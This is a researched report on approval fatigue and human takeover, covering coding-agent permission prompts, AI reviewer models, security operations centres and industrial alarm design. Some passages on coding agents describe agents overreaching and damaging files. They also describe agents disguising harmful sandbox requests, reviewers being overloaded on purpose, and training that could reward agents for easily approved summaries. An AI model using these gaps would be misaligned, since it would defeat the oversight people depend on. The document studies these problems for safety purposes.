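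Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. Anthropic takes the higher figure as a sign that many users click without thinking. But the approval rate alone can't distinguish careful users from careless ones, because if only 1% of requests are dangerous, a perfectly careful reviewer would still approve 99% of them.

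Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This suggests that they read some requests, although they may reject a plan because it is a poor way to do the job rather than because they see danger in it.

### Why tired users give the agent more autonomy

A user fed up with approval requests could go back to writing the code by hand, but that might take hours, while switching off the requests takes seconds. Users of early automatic insulin pumps had to leave automatic mode to escape its demands, but coding agents have settings that stop the requests and leave the automation running. On the ten-level scale, a user who switches off the requests moves from level 5, where nothing happens without approval, to level 7 or above, which is further from manual control.

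Many users have turned off at least some approval requests. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a request. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission requests. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users had rules allowing every command beginning with "python". Since a Python program can do almost anything on a computer, such a rule removes most of the protection.

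*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had chosen automatic approval, which some developers call "YOLO mode". The paper attributes this choice to sessions with hundreds of requests. It also counts 31 cases in which the request did not make the command's effect clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions. The reports leave out sessions where nothing went wrong, so they cannot show how risky automatic approval is.

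People also switch off requests for reasons other than fatigue. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports an Anthropic study of Claude Code use in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Anthropic described the rise as a "steady accumulation of trust". Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some had probably stopped approving each step and instead watched the agent and stepped in when needed. That works only if they notice mistakes unprompted, which people generally do badly.

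Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. They can still inspect the code later, but a command may delete something or read a secret and leave no trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. Knowing the risk evidently did not make them careful, though heavy users may simply hear about more incidents. The sample was not representative of developers in general.

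Letting users write their own rules in advance may not help either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares such rules with individual approval requests and with automated review. Yan, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) summarize this experiment in *Let the Agent Do It?* and report that 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The rules blocked less overreach, meaning actions beyond what the user had asked for, than either alternative. People had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

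Based on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners, Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. If a system learns from a tired user's clicks, it could treat them as a preference for fewer checks.

### Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer

If each needless request makes a reviewer less reliable, escalating more actions could eventually let more dangerous ones through. Turan (2026) simulated this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* with 125 agent actions, many deliberately hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked, and counted the last two groups (83 actions) as dangerous.

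The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, the capacity C. After n reviews, where n is greater than C, the chance of catching a dangerous action is:

reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (n − C), but never less than 0.2

With a capacity of 25 reviews, the reviewer's reliability falls by two percentage points with each review after the 25th and reaches its minimum of 20% at the 65th. A dangerous action can get through because the filter never escalates it or because the tired reviewer approves it. Raising the escalation rate reduces the first kind of failure and increases the second.

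| Capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at the best rate | Let through when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the reviewer has a capacity of 25, the best policy sends them 80 of the 125 actions and lets through about 35 of the 83 dangerous ones. Escalating all 125 lets through more, about 47, because the reviewer handles the last 60 at 20% reliability and approves four in five of the dangerous ones among them.

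Turan assumed the fatigue curve and tested no human reviewers. As Turan points out, the best escalation rate is below 100% because of that assumption. If the reviewer never tired, escalating everything would be safest, because this filter could escalate every dangerous action only by escalating practically all the safe ones too. The simulated reviewer also never recovers from fatigue, as a real one could by taking a break.

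The percentages would not carry over to ordinary work, because two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous, compared with about 1% of the requests in OpenAI's snapshot. It is also not obvious which actions should count as dangerous. Turan had a language model label the set in the role of three reviewers, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the "cautious" one called 45 safe.

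Fatigue is a security weakness as well, because someone could deliberately overload a reviewer so that a harmful request goes unnoticed.

### What reviewers caught in a test

Two months after Turan's paper, Anthropic published results from 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions. Two of the four combinations in the table come from subtraction.

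| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode caught 89%. Testers refused the command about 17% of the time when they saw it early in a session, and about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests.

The decline is consistent with fatigue, but the testers were inattentive from the start. Even early in the session, they did slightly worse than Turan's simulated reviewer did when most tired. Reducing the number of requests might therefore help less than the simulation implies, unless it also changes the habits people already have when they start a session.

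Anthropic was making the case for its own product. Developers at work might do better than the testers, who had no code of their own to lose. The people who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Still, a bias would have to be very large to explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%.

### Handing the review to another model

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. Its reviewing model first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, then reasons at more length about anything it has flagged. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, and misses on 52 real cases of agents going beyond their instructions.

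| Review | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick judgement alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick judgement, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but more than doubles the misses, the same trade-off as raising an alarm threshold. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic said that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, but its later experiment suggests that few people check that carefully.

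Automated review also changes when the person gets involved. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Approval requests become much rarer and more likely to matter, but by the time one arrives, the agent may have worked alone for hours, and the user has to find out what it was doing and why its actions were blocked. Anthropic's tests measured how often dangerous actions got through, not how well people handle this handover.

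Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI warn that their reviewing model does not guarantee security. It reviews only requests to leave the sandbox, and an agent hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless.

### Whether overseeing agents weakens the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that fatigue within a session is part of a wider problem, summed up as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who supervise an agent have to follow its plan, judge each action as an expert would and get their own work done, while the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it. These supervisors approve by habit and gradually lose track of the task. Because the agent does the work, they also get less practice in the skills they need to judge it, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators.

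Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents using people's approvals. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training may produce more of them, making careful checking even less likely. Developers can cause this unintentionally by treating approval as evidence that the work was good.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three opposing views, the first of which is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent needs someone to authorise actions while it is carrying out a plan. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to adapt in time. This reply is only partly convincing, because people can get better at difficult tasks, and experienced users do interrupt their agents more.

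Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the view that better explanations and activity logs will solve the problem, but point out that an explanation helps only someone with the attention and skill to question it. They want employers to provide breaks, rotation and practice without AI, because a clearer screen does little for a person who has been approving requests all day.

The third view is that agents will become so well aligned with people's wishes that oversight will be unnecessary. The objection is that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, and that training on human preferences cannot provide it if the people giving feedback have stopped checking.

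The paper reviews existing research and reports no new experiment. Its evidence on approval fatigue is fairly direct, but much of its evidence on lost skill comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing. The feedback loop remains a hypothesis. In Wu and colleagues' survey, most developers said agents had reduced their workload, but many found supervising the agents mentally demanding. The second finding fits the claim that oversight is tiring, but a single survey can't show whether anyone's judgement has declined.

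### Security operations centres

Cybersecurity teams had this problem well before AI agents. A security operations centre monitors an organisation's computers for signs of attack. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a fourteen-month field study at a large university's centre, describes the first stage of the work, in which analysts review an alert, gather evidence from logs and other tools, decide whether the activity is harmless or needs escalation, and record the result. They need to know the organisation's systems and users as well as the formal procedures.

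That local knowledge matters because many alerts are accurate but have an innocent explanation, such as an employee working from an unusual place. Better attack detection would not remove these alerts unless the software also had information about what was normal for that organisation. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic's *99% False Positives* (2022) is part of the evidence for Conklin and colleagues' point that analysts learn to ignore such alerts. It is a qualitative study of analysts' views, so the figure in its title is not a measured rate.

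AI now does some of the first sorting of alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) surveys this research, which includes systems that rank alerts by how unusual they are. Language models can also investigate an alert and write out their reasoning for an analyst to check. Conklin and colleagues point out that these write-ups also arrive faster than anyone can read them, so they may overload the analyst just as the alerts did.

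Analysts seem to prefer more limited help. In a long-term study of a working centre by Singh and colleagues (2025), which Conklin and colleagues summarise, analysts used language models to make sense of alerts and gather context, but seldom to make the final decision. Singh and colleagues recommended that the models present evidence instead of a verdict. This keeps the analyst involved but saves less time, since someone still has to decide on every alert.

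Automatic sorting could also remove the work that new analysts learn from. The university centre had 10 to 20 student analysts at a time and was partly meant to train them. If software closed most routine alerts, students would see fewer ordinary cases and might find it harder to recognise an unusual one.

### Adjusting escalation to the operator's load

Turan's simulated reviewer tires only from reviewing. The submarine sailor in Conklin and colleagues' scenario has duties besides monitoring the cybersecurity display, and the sailor's capacity depends mostly on what the vessel is doing. Conklin and colleagues propose estimating that capacity from data the submarine already records, because measuring brain activity or heart rate on watch would be impractical.

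The system would estimate load and exposure separately. Load is how busy the crew is, and it counts as high if, for example, the submarine is tracking more than 15 other vessels or has made three or more manoeuvres in the past hour. Exposure is how likely a real cyberattack is at that moment, and it rises when outside communications are active.

| Situation | Load | Exposure | Effect on escalation |
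|---|---|---|---|
| Routine communications | Low | High | The sailor sees more alerts |
| Evading a torpedo with no outside connection | High | Low | The system holds back low-value alerts |
| Busy, with communications active | High | High | Depends on the alert's importance and whether experts ashore can help |

Depending on the risk and the sailor's capacity, the system could handle an alert itself and log it, show the sailor only the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning, request a full review, or refer the case to specialists ashore. Referral is impossible when the submarine is deep and out of contact, so the sailor may have to manage without help.

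Holding back alerts from a busy person makes sense if that person would have missed them anyway. If the sailor would have caught some of them, holding them back means missing those in return for better attention to the rest. The busiest periods are often also when an attack would do the most damage. Conklin and colleagues try to limit this risk by holding back only low-value alerts, but the system has to identify those correctly, which Turan's filter shows can be hard in ambiguous cases.

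The sailor could also come to trust the system too much. The proposal therefore requires the system to save every alert it handles on its own for later inspection, and to send the sailor some alerts for review at regular intervals even when it could handle them itself.

Nobody has tested the proposal. Conklin and colleagues' central hypothesis is that the submarine's own data can predict when people review alerts badly, and they say the thresholds need calibration against records of human performance. The load estimate also covers the whole control room, so it could be low while the one sailor watching the display is exhausted.

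## Designs that keep manual control usable

The proposed submarine system would hold back alerts when the sailor is busy. In most industries, engineers first ask whether each alarm should exist, and only later consider how the automation could make manual takeover easier.

### Removing alarms that need no action

Alarm rationalisation is a review of every alarm in a system to establish what it warns of, what the operator should do about it and how much time the operator has. If the operator has nothing to do, the reviewers remove the alarm, though the system can still log the signal. They record the reason for keeping each remaining alarm. In The Mission to Seafarers' *Lloyd's Register brings alarm management strategies to the IMO*, the researcher Asger Christian Schliemann Haug says the purpose is to give the crew a realistic chance to respond, though he remarks that many people first take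 the review for a "colouring exercise".

ABB reports that a review at an Egyptian gas plant cut alarms from 400 to 8 every ten minutes, and that unplanned shutdowns fell from 25 to 6 a year. ABB led that project and chose it as a success story, so other plants would probably see smaller improvements.

A review can also remove an alarm that matters. Reviewers know the faults they have seen, and an alarm that is useless in normal operation may be the first sign of a rare fault. Reviewers also can't safely judge an alarm by whether operators respond to it. At Toledo, nobody appears to have acted on the high-flow alarm, although it was correct and important.

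### Repairing the equipment behind the alarms

Many alarms stop when someone repairs the equipment. In a pilot project on a large cruise ship, Lloyd's Register and the crew worked through the ten most frequent alarms. They corrected badly installed valves, replaced faulty sensors and tuned existing systems, without any new technology. Alarms fell by 21% in the first week, equivalent to 101,925 fewer in six months. Further work cut another 27%, or 121,600 alarms. Marine Link reports an overall reduction of almost 50% over six months.

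These figures imply that the ship had about 485,000 alarms in six months before the project, or roughly 110 an hour. About 60 an hour would remain afterwards, twice the benchmark of 30. A second cruise ship cut its alarms by 32% in seven days. Neither result has a comparison ship, so weather or a change of route could account for part of the one-week drop.

Lloyd's Register also estimates that fixing the ten most frequent alarms on a ship could remove nearly 40% of all alarms. Those ten make up close to that share on average, so Lloyd's Register is assuming that repairs would eliminate them completely. In its first week, the pilot achieved about half that reduction. The international standard's target is for the top ten to make up no more than 1% to 5% of all alarms, so there is still plenty of room for improvement.

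Repairs mostly remove alarms that repeat day after day. They would do much less to reduce a flood like the one on the *Viking Sky*, where most alarms probably reported real consequences of the blackout.

The Lloyd's Register team, quoted by The Maritime Executive, warns that changing alarm settings before fixing the process could mask the underlying problem. For example, if a worn pump makes the pressure fluctuate, a less sensitive alarm will stay silent while the pump gets worse.

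### Deadbands and delays

As in the earlier temperature example, a deadband stops a noisy reading from setting off an alarm repeatedly. exida's *Why should I use an alarm deadband* lists the starting values recommended in EEMUA 191: 5% for flow, 2% for level and pressure, and 1% for temperature. These are normally percentages of the operating range. Octave's *Taming the wild alarm system* claims that almost every control system has hundreds of sensors with the deadband set to zero. Octave sells software that finds such problems, but fixing them costs very little. However, a deadband keeps the alarm on for longer, and if the reading rises again before the alarm clears, the operator gets no new warning.

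With an on-delay, an alarm sounds only if the reading stays past the threshold for a set period. OPC Foundation's *B.1.5 Example for On-Delay, Off Delay and ReAlarmTime* gives the example of a motor that briefly draws a large current when it starts. An off-delay lets the alarm sound at once but keeps it on until the reading has been normal for a while, so a string of short alarms becomes one long one.

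Octave analysed one alarm for which 93% of activations lasted 15 seconds or less. An on-delay of 30 seconds would have removed more than 96% of them, while an off-delay of a minute would have removed about 72%. But the off-delay doesn't reduce the operator's warning time. Octave recommends using no on-delay by default and assessing each urgent alarm separately before adding one.

The mathematics of an on-delay is simple if each reading is independent of the one before. Let p be the share of normal readings that happen to lie above the threshold. The chance that n readings in a row all lie above it is:

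chance = pⁿ

If p is 12%, the chance is 1.4% for two readings in a row and 0.17% for three. Adnan's *Performance Assessment and Systematic Design of Industrial Alarm Systems* (2013) applied this kind of calculation to a flow measurement taken once a second at an oil-sands plant. In the table, the alarm turns on after n readings in a row above the threshold and off after n in a row below it. The threshold is set so that the alarm is wrongly on during normal running as often as it is wrongly off during a fault.

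| Readings in a row (n) | Share of time the alarm is wrong | Average delay in detecting a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.19% | 1.28 s |
| 3 | 0.64% | 2.75 s |
| 4 | 0.11% | 4.44 s |
| 5 | 0.02% | 6.37 s |

In an hour of normal running, the alarm would be wrongly on for nearly two minutes with n = 2 and for less than a second with n = 5, but the operator would hear of a real fault about five seconds later. That delay hardly matters to someone who has ten minutes to respond, but it matters a great deal in a car. Uber's one-second wait before braking was in effect an on-delay.

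Real noise often changes slowly, so one high reading tends to follow another. In that case, a delay removes fewer false alarms than the formula predicts.

A delay that works well for one fault can also be too slow for another. Adnan's second example is a pressure reading taken once a minute. With the threshold at 11.3 and n = 3, the alarm would detect a large fault in about two minutes but would take 17 minutes on average to detect a weaker fault on the same sensor. Lowering the threshold to 10.5 would cut the average for the weaker fault to a little over three minutes, with the alarm wrong 0.77% of the time. An engineer who tuned the alarm only on records of large faults would have no reason to notice that it detected weaker ones slowly.

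### Hiding alarms according to the plant's state

Alford (2019), in *Applying Alarm Management*, describes basic alarms as having a threshold and perhaps a deadband or delay, but no further logic. Extra logic can suppress alarms that are bound to follow from the plant's current state. For example, operators expect low flow downstream when a compressor trips, so the system can hide the low-flow alarms and show only the trip.

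Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (2021) describes a test with 11 operators from a Canadian ethylene plant. In a detailed simulator, a refrigeration compressor failed, and the operator had to isolate the plant by closing valves, shutting off pumps and burning off excess gas in a flare. The operator also had to discover that one valve had stayed open although the screen showed it as closed. Each operator did four runs, with and without state-based alarms and with and without "safe park", an automated sequence that does most of the isolating.

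| Technique | What changed for the operator | Perceived workload | Gas burned |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-based alarms | About 5 alarms instead of 250 | Lower | About the same |
| Safe park | About 8 control actions instead of 120 | Lower | Lower |

The researchers counted the gas burned from the first alarm until the operator identified the faulty valve. Having only five alarms did not reduce this total, which suggests that it did not help operators find the valve much sooner. Perhaps this was because no alarm could identify a valve that the system recorded as closed, so operators had to work out which valve was faulty from other readings.

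The experiment has some weaknesses. Each of the four conditions used a different faulty valve, and some valves may have been easier to find than others. The operators knew that a valve would fail. They had also used safe park at work for years, while the reduced alarm list was new to them.

The main danger of this technique, as the stuck valve shows, is that suppression logic depends on correct information about the plant's state. If the system wrongly records a valve as closed, it might hide the flow alarm that would reveal the error. Designers can reduce this risk by hiding only alarms that should clear within a known time, and showing any that persist.

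### Showing the first cause

Marking the alarm that probably started the flood can also shorten the search. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Every Alarm Has a Cause*, tested several ways to find it in simulated telecom networks, where their software recorded the true cause of every alarm. The simplest was to pick the device that had raised the earliest critical alarm.

| Method | Cases in which the first choice was correct |
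|---|---|
| Earliest critical alarm | 65.0% |
| Language model that could query a graph of the network | 62.5% |
| The same model without the graph | 60.0% |
| The researchers' own method, based on timing | 57.5% |

The simple rule won 13 of 15 runs and was right 77.3% of the time on real alarms from an operator. This result is easier to believe because Mandarapu and Kunkunuru had no obvious interest in seeing their own method lose. However, the gaps are small, and all four figures would fit a test of only 40 incidents, in which one incident changes a score by 2.5 percentage points.

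Even the best method was wrong in about a third of the simulated cases. If a screen showed only the suspected cause, the operator would begin by investigating the wrong device in many floods. It is therefore more useful to show the suspected cause as a starting point and keep the other alarms within reach. On-delays can make the cause harder to identify by changing the order in which alarms sound. If the failed pump's low-flow alarm has a 15-second delay and a downstream alarm has none, the downstream alarm may sound first. A system can avoid this by ranking alarms by when each reading crossed its threshold.

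*LMT* (2026) describes a statistical method for learning from alarm text which parts of a plant tend to raise alarms first. In a simulated process, trouble spread from the feed to the reactor, then to the catalyst and distillation column, and finally to the recovery unit and safety systems. An operator with alarms from all these areas could use this order to start with the feed. But the earliest alarm is not always the cause, since a reactor alarm with a tight threshold may sound before a feed alarm with a loose one.

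### Shelving an alarm for a while

Shelving lets an operator hide a nuisance alarm for a limited time before it returns. This is useful when a broken sensor keeps triggering an alarm and the spare part has not arrived. At the petrochemical plant where one alarm sounded 921 times in a week, shelving it for a 12-hour shift would have saved the operator about 66 interruptions.

Proper shelving is recorded and temporary, unlike the ship engineers' habit of silencing alarms without acknowledging them. It still removes the warning while the alarm is shelved, and an operator coming on shift may not know that it is missing. The guidance ABB presents limits shelved alarms to fewer than 30 and prohibits unauthorised suppression. Close to 30 missing warnings is still a lot to remember during an upset. Shelving the same alarm every shift in effect removes it without the review that should come first.

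### Alarms that state how certain they are

An ordinary alarm gives the same signal whether the evidence for a fault is strong or barely over the threshold. A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, has at least two active levels, such as amber for a possible fault and red for a probable one.

The very good detector from the earlier worked example makes 100,000 checks, with a real fault present in 100 of them. Suppose the designer grades its alarms by keeping the original threshold for amber and adding a higher one for red, set to catch 90% of faults.

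| Signal | Real faults | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single alarm | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| Red | 90 | About 37 | 71% |
| Amber | 9 | About 962 | 0.9% |

With the same sensor and the same total number of signals, the operator now has 127 red alarms that deserve an immediate response, and can check the amber ones when time allows. But operators may learn to ignore amber alarms altogether, because fewer than one in a hundred is real. They would then miss nine of the faults that the detector had caught.

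In the late 1980s, Sorkin and colleagues tested graded alarms that used coloured lights and synthetic speech. Participants kept a target in place while deciding whether a set of numbers contained a signal, and automated monitoring could improve performance on both tasks. Bustamante and Bliss later found that people with graded alarms responded to fewer alarms overall but to more of the true ones. The difference was most noticeable under high workload, when operators most need help choosing which alarms to answer.

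Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, point out that people with an ordinary alarm tend either to ignore it, which is unsafe, or to check every alarm, which takes time from other work. They argue that grading alarms by how likely a fault is may also protect trust, because an amber warning means only that a fault is possible, and people may not count it as an error if there is no fault.

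Not all the evidence favours extra alert levels. Wickens and Colcombe found that three levels were no better than two for student pilots watching for nearby aircraft. These pilots may have had less to gain than people in other studies, because nearly three-quarters of the basic alerts in one of the experiments were real, which left fewer false ones to sort out. In *Do We Really Need More Stages?*, Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey note that earlier work found benefits from three levels, but suggest that people given four might simplify the task by treating two of them alike.

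Operators can also judge an alarm if they can quickly see the data behind it. *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, by Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, describes such access as a countermeasure to the "cry wolf" effect. Checking the data works only if operators have time, so it suits a gradual-leak alarm better than a collision warning.

### Intermediate and adaptive levels of automation

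Even with a perfect alarm system, a person who has been idle for hours may struggle to take over. An intermediate level of automation keeps them involved by leaving the decisions to them. In Le Blanc and colleagues' simulation, the plant spent nearly 10 seconds less out of range after a pump fault when the computer needed approval than when it ran everything.

This involvement added about 1.6 seconds out of range to an ordinary minute. If every second out of range did equal harm, the approval version would be worthwhile only if faults occurred at least every six minutes or so. With rarer faults, it is worthwhile only if the seconds after a fault are much more dangerous than others, which they often are. It also stops being worthwhile if people stop thinking about what they approve, as many users of coding agents do. An intermediate level of automation probably works best when it gives people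 a few decisions an hour that need judgement.

Adaptive automation changes its level during operation. It might take over more tasks when the person is busy and return some when there is less to do, which would also give the person practice. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Rauffet, 2021) combines physiological measurements with data on the person's behaviour to estimate how busy they are.

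Kaber and Endsley's 2004 experiment tested several levels of automation with different schedules for switching control between the person and the computer. People performed the main task best at a low level of automation and had better awareness at intermediate levels. Longer automated periods let them do better on a second task. The level that gave the best performance did not do so with the schedule that worked best overall, so a designer can't choose the level and the schedule separately.

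Adaptive automation may also make things worse in an alarm flood caused by failing automation, because the operator's workload rises sharply and the system would respond by giving the automation more to do. The system also needs something like a deadband between the workload scores at which it takes over and hands back control. If it took over at 70 and handed back at 69, control could switch back and forth every few seconds, giving the operator one more thing to follow each time. Taking over at 80 and handing back at 60 would be steadier but slower to help.

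### Handing back control in steps

Many systems go from full automation to manual control in one step. On Air France 447, the pilots lost the autopilot, automatic thrust and the normal stall protection in quick succession. A stepwise design would keep whatever automation still had good data. In principle, such a design could have held the aircraft's nose angle and engine power without an airspeed reading while the pilots looked for the cause.

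In a plant, a step back to manual control can cover one section instead of one function. If a pump fails, the operator takes over that section and the computer keeps running the rest. Le Blanc and colleagues' adaptable version, in which participants chose which sections to automate, offers some support for this approach. After a pump fault, it did better than the automatic version but worse than the manual one. This was not a direct test of stepwise reversion, because the participants had divided the work before the fault.

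The extra modes take work to build and test. Ten functions that can be switched on and off separately have 1,024 possible combinations, and a designer has to rule out or test the dangerous ones. Operators also have to know which mode the system is in. In the Patriot incident, the officer who ordered the launchers to "ready" expected them to prepare, but they launched. On the 737 MAX, switching off the autopilot let MCAS operate. Each step down in automation therefore needs a clear indication of what the machine will still do by itself, and the step should never start a new automatic function.

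### Showing how close the automation is to its limits

Operators can prepare to take over if they can see that the automation is nearing its limits. *OperAItor* (2026), which tests AI agents as operators of a simulated chemical process, describes the usual problem, in which one fault may set off several alarms at once when the automatic controllers are already at their limits from compensating for it. By then, the operator has little room left to correct the fault.

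In the earlier example of a leaking tank, an automatic valve hid the growing leak for 20 minutes. A display of the valve's remaining capacity would have shown after ten minutes that half was gone, leaving the operator another ten minutes to investigate before the level began to fall. The display needs no new sensor, since the controller already has the valve's position.

In *Robot Health Indicator*, Ramesh, Englund and colleagues (2023) tested a more general display. Eight people guided a simulated robot through obstacles, rough ground and sensor noise, and could switch between automatic navigation and a joystick. At the same time, they compared pairs of three-dimensional shapes on a second screen. In one condition, a bar changed gradually from green to red as the robot became more impaired.

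| Measure | With the bar | Without the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the robot's "unhealthy" time under manual control | 65% | 45% |
| Accuracy in comparing shapes | 90% | 95% |

With the bar, people took over more when the robot was in trouble, but they did slightly worse on the other task, probably because they had one more thing to watch. Total time hardly changed. The robot was in poor condition for 62% of the run with the bar and 78% without it, but that difference could easily be chance. Each condition had its own arena, so differences in terrain could explain part of the results, and eight people is a very small sample.

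Three participants thought the colours sometimes did not match the robot's condition, and one did not know what to do when the bar was amber. If people trust the health display, a wrong one is worse than none, because a green bar could keep them from checking a robot that is about to fail. Graded alarms can cause the same confusion as the amber bar, so each level needs its own agreed response.

### Scheduled manual practice

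Operators who may have to take over manually need recent practice at it. The trainee pilots in the 1971 study forgot a good deal of procedure within four months. This suggests that annual practice is too infrequent for complicated procedures, though experienced staff may remember them for longer.

In Le Blanc and colleagues' plant, an hour of manual practice on the real system would have added nearly six minutes out of range. A simulator avoids this and can also reproduce failures that nobody would cause on purpose, but it costs money to build and keep up to date.

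Practice can also prepare people for the wrong event. The crews of the *Viking Sky* and Air France 447 had rehearsed only simplified versions of what happened. The ethylene scenario is a better model because it combined a familiar emergency with hundreds of alarms, a false reading and a second fault. Staff should also practise deciding to shut down, because the operators at Toledo and Milford Haven might have avoided disaster by doing so earlier.

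### A safe state that needs no operator

All these measures assume that a person will take over in time. With an automatic safe state, nobody has to take over for the first few minutes, or at all. Safe park is a partial example, because the operator still made about eight control actions. But the software did more than 90% of the work of isolating the plant, so the operator had time to look for the stuck valve. The ethylene plant had used such automation for about 20 years and tested the software on its simulator, which Chemical Processing describes as one of the keys to developing it.

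Putting a plant into a safe state interrupts production and can itself do harm, because outages bring sudden changes in pressure and temperature that raise the risk of a leak. The shutdown sequence can also fail because of the same false signals that appear on the operator's screen. If a valve's signal shows it closed when it is still open, the software may complete every step and leave the plant unsafe. A safe-state design therefore needs independent confirmation, such as a flow reading beyond the valve, as well as power and controls that the original fault cannot disable.

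Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, apply similar reasoning to AI agents that place orders or route vehicles. They argue that an agent should get more autonomy only if each safety requirement has a measurable signal, a response fixed in advance and a named person to whom problems are reported. The paper is conceptual and includes no field test. Some actions also need to be checked beforehand because they cannot be undone by stopping the agent, such as sending a payment or deleting a file.

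### Choosing between takeover and a safe state

False alarms affect this choice too, because an automatic stop needs something to trigger it. Suppose that an unnecessary stop and a necessary one each cost £50,000, and a failed takeover does £20 million of damage. If every trigger were real, stopping automatically would be cheaper than relying on the person once the person failed more than about once in 400 faults:

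50,000 / 20,000,000 = 0.0025

If only 9% of triggers are real, the plant stops about eleven times for each real fault, at a total cost of £550,000. Stopping is then worthwhile only if the person fails more than about once in 36 faults. If 71% of triggers are real, as for the red alarms above, the threshold is about once in 280. These estimates leave out deaths and the cost of keeping the person trained and on duty, both of which favour stopping. Even so, frequent false triggers would give managers a financial reason to disable the automatic stop, much as they give operators a reason to ignore an alarm.

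| Condition | Favours keeping a person able to take over | Favours an automatic safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Dangerous or impossible, as in an airliner at altitude | Possible within the time budget, as for many plants and cars |
| Time budget | Several minutes or more | Seconds |
| Machines per person | One or a few | Dozens |
| Manual practice | Frequent, in realistic conditions | Rare |
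| Type of fault | Unfamiliar, with doubtful sensor readings | Well understood and easy to detect |

These conditions can conflict. A robotaxi has a short time budget and shares its remote staff with dozens of other cars, both of which favour a safe state. But people are better at handling unusual problems such as a flooded street or a blocked intersection, and the car may have nowhere good to stop. The reserve staff discussed earlier would help in such cases only if the car could wait safely until one of them was free.

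Where possible, designers can combine both approaches so that the machine first reaches a stable condition and a person then diagnoses the fault without a deadline. People no longer have to react within seconds, but someone must still be able to tell whether the plant is really isolated and restart it safely, and must keep practising both skills.

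## Testing and legal requirements for human takeover

A company that counts on people to take over needs evidence that they can, and getting it requires a test that resembles a real upset. Training records show who attended a course, and an inspection shows whether the manual controls work, but neither shows whether the night shift could find a stuck valve while hundreds of alarms arrive.

### A realistic takeover test

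Such a test could go like this:

1. The testers pick a failure that the automation cannot handle and that sets off an alarm flood. The plant's own logs are a good source, because they contain the false and repeating alarms that someone inventing a scenario would tend to leave out.
2. They add a misleading reading, such as the shut valve that appeared open at Milford Haven.
3. They use whoever is on duty, in the usual numbers, including at night.
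4. They start the failure without notice. Staff in a simulator know that something may go wrong, so the testers can run several routine sessions and put the failure in only one of them.
5. They continue until the process is stable, or for several hours if people would have to keep working by hand.

A refinery or an airline needs a simulator to test whether people can take over from automation. Software is easier to test during normal use. Anthropic's testers saw a dangerous command that never ran, and an employer could insert similar requests into ordinary work to test its staff.

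| Measure | How to take it | What a poor result may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the right diagnosis | From the first usable warning until someone names the actual fault | The alarms hide the cause, or staff do not know the process well enough |
| Time to stable control | From the same warning until the readings have stayed within limits for a set period | Staff are out of practice, or the controls are blocked or slow |
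| Alarms missed | Share of the alarms needing action that nobody acted on in time | There are too many alarms, or staff distrust them |
| Manual throughput | Work done by hand in an hour, compared with what arrives in a busy hour | There are too few people or terminals |

Testers need both times because a crew can do well on one and badly on the other. The Ethiopian Airlines pilots called for the right switches within minutes but never regained control. Testers should count a missed alarm only if it needed action, since a crew that ignores 240 pointless alarms out of 250 may have done everything right.

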